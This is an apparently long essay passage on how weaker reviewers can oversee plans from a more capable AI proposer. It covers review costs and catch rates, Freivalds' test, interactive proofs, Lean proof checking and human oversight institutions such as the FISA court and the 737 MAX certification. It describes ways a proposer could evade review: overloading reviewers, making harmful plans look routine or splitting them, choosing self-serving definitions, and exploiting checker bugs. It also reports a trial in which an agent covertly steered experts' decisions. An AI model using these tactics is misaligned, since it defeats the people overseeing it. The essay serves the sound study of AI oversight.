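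Copies solve the problem of unread plans. If ten copies of a reviewer each read 100 different plans, they examine all 1,000 and stop 60% of the bad ones again. To stop more than 60%, several copies would have to read the same plan, and this helps much less. Yang and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.6 Sol, counting a bug as found if it appeared among the five top-ranked comments:

| Reviewer | Bugs found | Cost |
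| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent | 57.3% | 1 |
| Three copies, with a further agent merging their comments | 60.8% | 3.6 |
| Five copies, merged in the same way | 62.0% | 5.5 |
| Three different models, merged in the same way | 59.8% | 3.5 |
| One agent told to report its findings more fully | 62.7% | 0.9 |

Three copies with independent errors would have found about 92% of the bugs. Shared blind spots could explain the shortfall, but three different models did no better than three copies. Some bugs are probably hard for every current model, and the merging step may have dropped some correct comments.

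*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from mixing models. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code and text, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer. The study is small, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews.

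Adding copies of a reviewer doesn't help if they all believe the same false statement. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, every model endorsed a faulty line of code because the author's description and a note in the code both described what the line was supposed to do. If the access-control plan states that its inventory is complete, ten copies of a reviewer may all accept this without checking.

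### What review costs

Routine AI review currently costs less than the work it checks. In April 2026, the developers in He and colleagues' study each used about $856 worth of one AI coding tool and submitted about 44 changes, or roughly $19 per change. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests, took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per change. The figures come from different code and different models, but they suggest that a company that can pay for AI-written changes can also pay for an AI to read each one.

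For that price, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in public projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% five months earlier. The reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. Most failures happened after the agent had opened the right file. Across the six leading models tested, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The tests did not measure false alarms, so they do not show how many good changes such reviewers would hold up.

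Checking a proposal can take far more computation than making one. A proposer can write "the inventory lists every server" in an instant, but a reviewer has to query the whole network to verify it. A proposer could deliberately overload its reviewers by filling its plans with such claims. The managers can shift the work back to the proposer by refusing any plan that lacks evidence for its claims.

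### Choosing what to read

If the reviewers cannot read every plan, they can read the riskiest ones. If the tenth they choose contains half of the bad plans, they stop 50% × 60%, or 30%, of bad plans instead of 6%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 13% of the programmers surveyed already used AI to decide which proposed changes deserved their attention.

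Targeted review works less well if the proposer knows how the reviewers choose plans, because the proposer can make a harmful plan look routine or split it into several that look harmless. Choosing plans by what they can affect is safer than choosing them by how they are described. For example, a plan that changes who can log in to the servers deserves review even if its description seems routine.

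Random checks are harder to evade. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. Such audits are good at detecting repeated failures. If auditors examine 2% of a team's work and always recognise a lack of understanding, a team that never understands what it approves has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 pieces of work undetected. But the same audit has a 98% chance of missing a single disastrous plan, so sampling cannot replace review of the most dangerous changes.

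The managers could instead limit how many plans the proposer can submit each day. This would keep the reviewers from falling behind and make the proposer choose which plans matter most. But it would also give the proposer a reason to put more into each plan, so the managers would have to limit the size of plans as well as their number.

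## Claims a weaker system can verify for itself

The managers can slow the proposer down until its reviewers can keep up, but some claims don't require this. For these, the proposer can supply evidence that a far weaker reviewer can check quickly and with almost no risk of error. Such claims are the best reason to doubt that joint decisions need systems of roughly equal capability.

### Testing a product without redoing it

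Suppose the proposer multiplies two large tables of numbers, or *matrices*, A and B, to predict how traffic will spread across the servers, and reports the result as C. Each entry of the true product combines a row of A with a column of B. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the usual method takes about n³ multiplications, which is a trillion for n = 10,000.

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a test that needs much less computation. The reviewer tosses a coin n times and records the results as a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result to get A(Br), and multiplies C by r to get Cr. If C is the product of A and B, then A(Br) equals Cr, so any difference proves that C is wrong.

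For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposer reports 51 as the last entry. There are four equally likely lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error caught? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
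| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The test misses a wrong product at most half the time, whatever the size of the tables. When C has a wrong entry, the reviewer can be imagined to toss the coin for that entry's column last. Changing this toss from 0 to 1 adds the entry's error to the gap between the two results in that row. The gap can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error.

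Twenty rounds have at most a 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of missing a wrong product. A correct product always passes, so an approval multiplies the odds that C is right by more than a million. For n = 10,000, the twenty rounds take about six billion steps, or 0.6% of the work of multiplying the tables in the usual way.

Twenty copies of an AI reviewer would not offer the same guarantee, since they may all miss the same errors. Freivalds' rounds are independent because each uses fresh coin tosses. The guarantee holds however capable the proposer is, as long as it commits to C before the reviewer tosses the coins. If r = (1, 0) were revealed first, the proposer could put all its errors in the second column, where the check would miss them.

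### Questioning a much stronger prover

In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim the method covers, and even the most capable dishonest prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

Suppose the new access software has 40 on-off settings, and the proposer claims that no combination of them lets an outsider log in. A single insecure combination would disprove this, but there are about a trillion combinations, and if the claim is true, the proposer can't prove it with a single example.

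The solution is to turn the login rule into arithmetic. Take just two settings, x and y, and suppose an outsider gets in when x is on (1) and y is off (0). The expression x(1 − y) equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three, so adding it up over all four counts the insecure ones. The true count is 1, but a dishonest proposer says it is 0. The reviewer then proceeds as follows:

1. It asks for the count when x = 0 and the count when x = 1. The true answers are 0 and 1, but the proposer needs two numbers that add up to 0, so it says 0 and 0.
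2. The reviewer picks a random number, say 17, and asks about x = 17. No setting has this value, but the arithmetic still works. The total changes in a straight line as x changes, so the proposer's two answers commit it to a total of 0. The true total is 17 × (1 − 0) + 17 × (1 − 1) = 17.
3. The reviewer asks for the two parts of this total, for y = 0 and y = 1. The proposer again needs two numbers that add up to 0, and says 0 and 0.
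4. The reviewer picks another random number, say 5, for y. The proposer's answers imply a value of 0, but the reviewer works out 17 × (1 − 5) = −68 for itself and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so if the reviewer picks at random from a million values, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected at each pick. With 40 settings there are 40 picks, and the proposer's overall chance of going undetected is at most 1 in 25,000. A wider range of values lowers this chance further. If a setting appears several times in the expression, the line becomes a curve and the proposer has to send a few more numbers at each step.

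In a debate, a strong opponent would point out which half of the combinations the proposer was lying about. The random number makes this opponent unnecessary because it mixes the two halves, so a lie in either one almost always carries over to the next step. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved in 1990 that a limited verifier can check answers to every problem in PSPACE this way. Debate between two perfect players can settle the same class of problems.

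Shamir's result holds however much stronger the prover is. It assumes that the verifier does its arithmetic correctly, that the prover cannot predict the random numbers, and that the question has an exact mathematical form. It also assumes that the honest prover has unlimited computation. Adding up a trillion cases is feasible, but 400 settings would produce far too many cases to go through one by one, so an honest proposer might be unable to prove a true claim.

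### A small program that checks every step

A more common way to check a stronger system's reasoning is to demand a *formal proof*, which spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check such a proof by hand, but generally use a computer because it has so many steps. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on.

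One rule of logic says that anyone who has established P and "P implies Q" can conclude Q. To check a use of this rule, a program only has to confirm that the two Ps match and that the new line is Q. It doesn't need to know what P means or why the step is useful. Similarly, an arbiter can confirm that every move in a game between two chess champions was legal without being able to come up with any of those moves.

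Only the part of the program that applies the rules, called the *kernel*, has to be correct. Subramanian's notes for *Lecture 14* (2026) describe Lean's design as "a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms". HOL Light, an older checker, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines of code, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, so people can inspect it by hand.

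Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker will reject it and make the model try again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) tested this approach on open problems. The most capable agent solved 9 of 353 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. A simple loop that alternated between a model's attempts and Lean's checks solved the same 9, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

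### A proof that nobody had understood

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the 17 million lines of Lean with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Cornelißen notes in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that nobody had yet understood it.

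*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. Even so, on a large computer, one independent checker accepted it in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes.

Dozens of people built the proof from its source files and got the same export. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

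Other AI results in 2026 came with similar evidence. Hales mentions OpenAI's proof in September that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Four days earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had announced that Claude had turned a known proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People once spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about how densely spheres can be packed. When formal proofs took that much work, few reviewers could have insisted on one.

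The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. His description is fair for a reader who only hears that someone ran the check. But a reviewer that runs the checker itself isn't deferring to the proposer, because it would get the same verdict whoever had written the proof.

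The checker can still be faulty. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. According to Lean's *Language Reference* (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. In a post quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. The project *Lean4Lean* (2024) had found an earlier bug of this kind while trying to prove parts of the kernel correct.

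An independent checker called nanoda did not have the July bug. But Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit that bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda. Using several checkers therefore protects well against accidents, but less well against a capable proposer that looks for a flaw in each.

### Proofs about software

Proof checkers also work on software, which is closer to what the data centre needs. Programmers often use *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but can still miss one that exposes a flaw. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

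OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that the tested code would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The article reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. A weak reviewer could verify the proofs by running the program that checks them, even though no reviewer could read that much.

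EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 specified ways into the code and hold for a mathematical model of one kind of processor running Linux. They rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, which is not enough to show that the libraries are secure. For example, a login program that admitted everyone could pass because it would not crash.

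### Stating the right claim

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what people meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

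People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard writes that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but readers might assume it did.

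The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. It takes two lines, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof. By contrast, Axiom Math's computer-checked classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, since a careless definition would probably have made the theorem false.

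A proof is weaker evidence if the proposer could gain from a bad definition, because it could choose one that makes a harmful plan provably "safe". The managers should therefore write the statement to be proved, or take it from a trusted library, before the proposer starts the proof.

Software has the same problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes describing the system and choosing what to prove about it. They work for a company that sells help with this, but Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

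### When there is no formal statement

The managers most want to know whether the access-control plan leaves people in control of the servers, but nobody has stated this formally. They could require that a named manager be able to shut down any server within a minute, and the proposer might prove that its software allows this. But the managers could still depend on the proposer to tell them when a shutdown is needed. The more capable the proposer, the better it will be at finding plans that satisfy the formal statement but defeat its purpose. The capability gap then affects how well the managers can write the statement, even if it no longer affects how well the reviewers can check the proof.

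The managers can still demand evidence that a weak reviewer can check. For example, if the plan includes a claim that 1,000 old servers are switched off, a technician could inspect 60 at random. Like the random audits of AI research, this would probably reveal a widespread error, but if only one server were still running, the inspection would find it just 6% of the time. Freivalds' test can catch a single wrong entry in a huge table because each round combines entries from every column, whereas inspecting one server reveals nothing about the others.

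The evidence must also come from somewhere the proposer can't alter. Login records that the proposer can edit don't prove whether a server is in use. The reviewer should choose which servers to inspect after the proposer has committed to its claim, just as it tosses its coins only after seeing C.

Splitting a plan into smaller parts can let a weak reviewer check each one, but parts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. One part might let only approved users log in, a second might let administrators approve users, and a third might let the proposer appoint administrators in an emergency. Each looks reasonable, but together they let the proposer admit anyone it likes. If 30% of bad plans go wrong only in combination, perfect checks on every part still catch no more than 70% of bad plans. Someone also has to confirm that the list of parts is complete, which is difficult for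 the same reason that the missing backup servers were hard to notice.

A third option is for reviewers to apply fixed rules, such as a cap on how many servers a plan may touch or a ban on changing the proposer's own permissions. An eloquent justification gives a reviewer no reason to make an exception. If a rule blocks 60% of bad plans and 5% of good ones, passing it multiplies the odds that a plan is good by about 2.4. Approval from the poor reviewer, which rejects 12% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, multiplies them by only 1.02.

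The rule's detection rate will fall if the proposer learns to work around it. An AI-assisted proof got past Lean's rules, even though they are far more precise than any company policy. The reviewer must also judge a plan by what it would change rather than by how the proposer describes it.

Strict rules will sometimes block an urgent security patch, so the managers will want exceptions. Deciding whether a case is urgent enough takes judgment, which gives the proposer another chance to persuade the reviewer. The managers could make every exception expire after a day unless the change passes the ordinary rules, but this would not help if the change did permanent damage before then.

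## Human institutions that review experts

When no proof or fixed rule can settle whether a plan is safe, human institutions often leave the judgment to people who know less than the expert proposing it. For example, judges approve wiretaps that intelligence agents request, and government engineers certify aircraft that manufacturers design.

Such reviewers fail for different reasons. A reviewer with too little *ability* would miss a flaw even with all the evidence. One with too little *information* could recognise the flaw but never sees the evidence for it. One with too little *rank* may see the flaw and keep quiet, or object and have no effect. The remedy depends on the cause. Training addresses a lack of ability, better access to records addresses a lack of information, and stronger protection for objectors addresses a lack of rank.

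### A court that hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers. Usually, FBI agents gather the facts, Justice Department lawyers write the application and a single federal judge rules on it. The proceedings are secret, and nobody represents the target.

Critics call the court a rubber stamp. From 1979 to 2012, it rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. In 2025, it approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and changed the orders in eight, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

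The usual reply is that most of the review happens before an application becomes final. The government must submit a draft at least seven days in advance, and it can amend or withdraw the draft if the court raises concerns. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that Congress has required the court since 2015 to publish its own figures, which count the drafts. In 2025, the court changed or refused 39% of the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches. It modified 82, denied 15 in part, denied three in full and granted the other 157 as submitted.

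The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same cases. The government also applied for business records three times in 2025. It counted all three applications as approved without changes, while the court counted all three as modified.

The court clearly does more than approve applications as submitted, but neither count measures what share of false statements it detects. A judge can narrow an order or ask for a clearer explanation without discovering a false statement in the application.

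Later audits found many such statements. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to say that Page was not a source.

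A different judge had approved each of the four applications. Their agreement added little, because they all relied on the same one-sided account. The department later conceded that at least two of the applications were invalid.

The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. FBI agents must keep a file of documents supporting the facts in each application, but the FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, about 20 each on average. The department judged only a few of these errors to be material. Still, the judges had little chance of finding any of the errors, because the files stayed with the FBI.

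The same court ruled against the government when it had the facts. In 2011, the government disclosed that the National Security Agency was collecting bundles of internet messages, some of them purely domestic. Judge John Bates concluded that the agency was collecting tens of thousands of domestic messages a year. He ruled this part of the programme unconstitutional and approved it only after the agency changed its rules. But the court had already approved the programme several times, and it learned of the problem only because the government disclosed it.

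### First officers and captains

In an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The captain is in command, so a first officer who sees the captain make a mistake has to correct a superior, sometimes within seconds.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. It identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged mistake was a cause of the accident.

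Some mistakes went unchallenged much more often than others:

| Original mistake | Number | Recorded as unchallenged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| Poor tactical decision | 51 | 28 (55%) |
| Poor handling of the aircraft | 46 | 9 (20%) |
| Failure to follow a procedure | 73 | 11 (15%) |

The evidence was sometimes unclear, so colleagues may not have challenged all the rest. But the pattern makes sense, because a first officer can point to a skipped checklist item without much argument, whereas questioning a decision can look like questioning the captain's authority. Of the 28 unchallenged decisions, 20 were failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad landing approach. When a captain fails to act, there is no obvious moment to speak, so it is easy for the first officer to wait and hope that the captain will act.

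The NTSB could not tell whether the silent pilots had missed the mistake or had noticed it and said nothing. Rank could explain the silence, but so could inexperience, since more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the job. The captain and first officer were also on their first day together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which this was known.

The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. If nothing else differed, accidents would be about four times as likely when the captain flies and the junior pilot monitors as when they swap roles. But captains may choose to fly in difficult conditions, and a NASA simulator experiment found that they take longer to make decisions while flying. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the difference.

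The study also can't show how often first officers speak up successfully, because the sample excludes flights where a challenge prevented an accident.

Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, which trains junior pilots to voice concerns and captains to listen. The NTSB recommended practising this in simulators, and suggested that the flying pilot make deliberate mistakes for the other pilot to catch. It also wanted captains to practise receiving challenges, and cited research showing that improved attitudes fade without repeated training.

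The evidence that such training prevents accidents is limited. *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), a review of 58 studies by Salas, Burke and colleagues, found that crews generally liked the training and often behaved differently afterwards, but that its effect on safety was unclear. The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of them, and in about 15 of those accidents the pilots had not correctly applied the principles of the training. Before a 1994 crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, that killed 37 people, the captain gave a wrong order and the first officer did not question it.

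### A manufacturer that helped to certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The review found that the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. The FAA at first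 kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated those too.

Delegation is common around the world, and the review did not consider it unsafe in itself. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge what it was delegating. Boeing had designed the software for certain high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it more aggressive without updating some of the certification documents. Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several documents, and even a careful reader at the FAA would not have learned key details, such as which sensors it used and how much control it had.

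The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had also withheld important information. In 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to report the test to the FAA and did not report it. In 2013, its staff decided not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function, because doing so could increase costs, certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with the decision.

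Rank also influenced the review. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. That year, one of these representatives raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the employee did not report them to the FAA. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety issues.

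Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about what the FAA knew. Although the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA's engineers may also have been less able to judge the design, since some had little experience. Even so, the joint review team believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, it would probably have made Boeing improve the design. If so, the FAA's lack of information and involvement mattered more than any lack of ability.

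Better information did not immediately improve the FAA's decision. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

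The FAA added a team of independent experts to its review of the redesigned software. Their work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a response to the crashes. The act requires manufacturers, among other things, to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. In a separate investigation, the committee's staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification. Such influence removes much of the benefit of having a regulator run its own tests.

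### Judges and expert agencies

Federal judges review the decisions of agencies that know far more than they do about pollution, medicines or wildlife. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to follow the law where it clearly answered the question at issue. Where the law was ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if they would have chosen another.

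Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) reports how often the agencies won:

| How the court treated the agency's view | Agency won |
| --- | --- |
| Applied the Chevron rule | 77.4% |
| Gave it weight according to how persuasive it was | 56.0% |
| Gave it no deference | 38.5% |

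The Chevron rule did not cause the whole difference. Courts had some choice about when to apply it, and it was more likely to cover interpretations an agency had adopted through a careful formal process. The gap was much smaller in the Supreme Court. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer found in *The Continuum of Deference* (2008) that agencies won about 76% of cases under Chevron and 66% when the Court applied no rule of deference.

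Barnett and Walker also separated the two steps of the Chevron rule. When appeals courts decided the case by finding the law clear, the agency won 39% of the time. When they found the law ambiguous and asked only whether the agency's interpretation was reasonable, it won 93.8% of the time. Like any approval rate, this figure can't show whether agencies rarely adopted unreasonable interpretations or the test was too weak to stop them.

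The Supreme Court overturned Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether herring fishers had to pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they may still learn from the agency's view. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies have "no special competence" in resolving ambiguities in laws, while courts do. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that many ambiguities are really scientific or policy questions, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein".

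They disagree partly about which side is the expert. A judge may know less biology than the agency but more about interpreting laws, and a single case can require both kinds of knowledge.

Unlike first officers, judges had the power to overrule the party they were reviewing, but they deferred because a rule required them to. The data centre's managers could create the same problem by telling reviewers to approve any plan that seems reasonable. Even a capable reviewer with a veto would then approve plans it considered worse than the alternatives.

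### Reviewers who knew less and succeeded

Judges can sometimes find a serious fault without much technical knowledge. In 1981, the US road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that manufacturers would mostly choose belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had failed to explain why it did not simply require airbags. The judges could notice this without knowing how an airbag works, because the original rule listed airbags as an option. By contrast, nothing in the access-control plan draws attention to the missing backup servers.

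In one group of hospitals, junior staff had both a clear test and the power to enforce it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reports a study of 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. Doctors inserting a tube into a large vein had to follow simple precautions, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with a particular disinfectant. Except in an emergency, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step.

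The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, and the hospitals made other changes too, so the nurses' checks may account for only part of the improvement. A nurse could do these checks without knowing how to insert a catheter. The checklist made mistakes visible, and the hospitals' backing made it easier to object to a senior colleague.

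An observer can also notice what the people in charge miss. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told the crew how to switch off the system that was moving the tail. He was as expert as the crew but did not have to fly the aircraft at the same time. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but not the switches that had solved the problem, so the crew of the flight that crashed did not have that information.

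### Ability, information and rank

In most of these cases, more than one weakness was present:

| Reviewer | Less ability | Less information | Less rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surveillance court judge | Probably not a major cause | Yes, the FBI held the files | No |
| First officer | Sometimes, since many were new | Usually not, since both pilots had the same instruments | Yes |
| FAA and its representatives at Boeing | Some engineers lacked experience | Yes, within the FAA | Yes, among the Boeing employees |
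| Judge reviewing an agency | On scientific questions | Sometimes | No, but a rule required deference |

AI reviewers can lack information just as human reviewers do, but the managers can do more about it. A judge has no time to read every FBI file, whereas an AI reviewer could check each claim in a plan against the original server logs. The logs must be complete and tamper-proof, and the reviewer needs the information in a usable form, as the scattered descriptions of MCAS show.

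Rank applies less directly to AI reviewers, which have no salary or promotion to lose, and the managers can remove the labels that have made some models defer to a "senior" partner. But the managers can recreate the pressure on Boeing's employees by replacing every reviewer that delays a popular plan, or by letting the proposer's developer retrain the reviewers to object less. Either practice will leave the most compliant reviewers in place, so someone other than the proposer's developer should choose and evaluate them.

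A reviewer's lack of ability is the hardest problem to fix, and the human cases offer the least guidance on it. The judges, pilots and engineers had roughly the same general intelligence as the people they reviewed, so giving them the facts could work well. Once someone explained that a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, any aviation engineer could see the danger. An AI reviewer far less capable than the proposer might have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows from them.

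The managers could test which weakness matters most by planting flaws in 100 plans. Suppose a reviewer rejects 20 of them under normal conditions, 50 when it can also read the server logs, and 60 when the managers then hide who wrote the plans. Missing information would account for 30 of the original 80 failures, and the proposer's identity for ten. The other 40 flaws would probably be beyond the reviewer's ability or need more time than it had. The managers would also have to include sound plans to check for false alarms.

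Human institutions can rarely run this test, because a judge who has already seen an application cannot forget it. With AI reviewers, the managers can run it by giving each version of a plan to a fresh copy of the same reviewer.

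## People reviewing the advice of stronger AI

People often have the final say over work by AI systems that are faster or better informed than they are. This is the closest observed case of a weaker reviewer with formal authority. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter.

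### Choices that followed a coin toss

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested that assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to work for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. In their task, the board of a fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end its advisory service for members. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4%, but the board had not defined productivity.

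The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- track how farms changed after joining, or compare members with non-members and adjust for their differences;
- estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- count every farm equally or give larger producers more weight.

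According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to decide whether the service met the board's standard.

For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin tosses, and none of them guessed.

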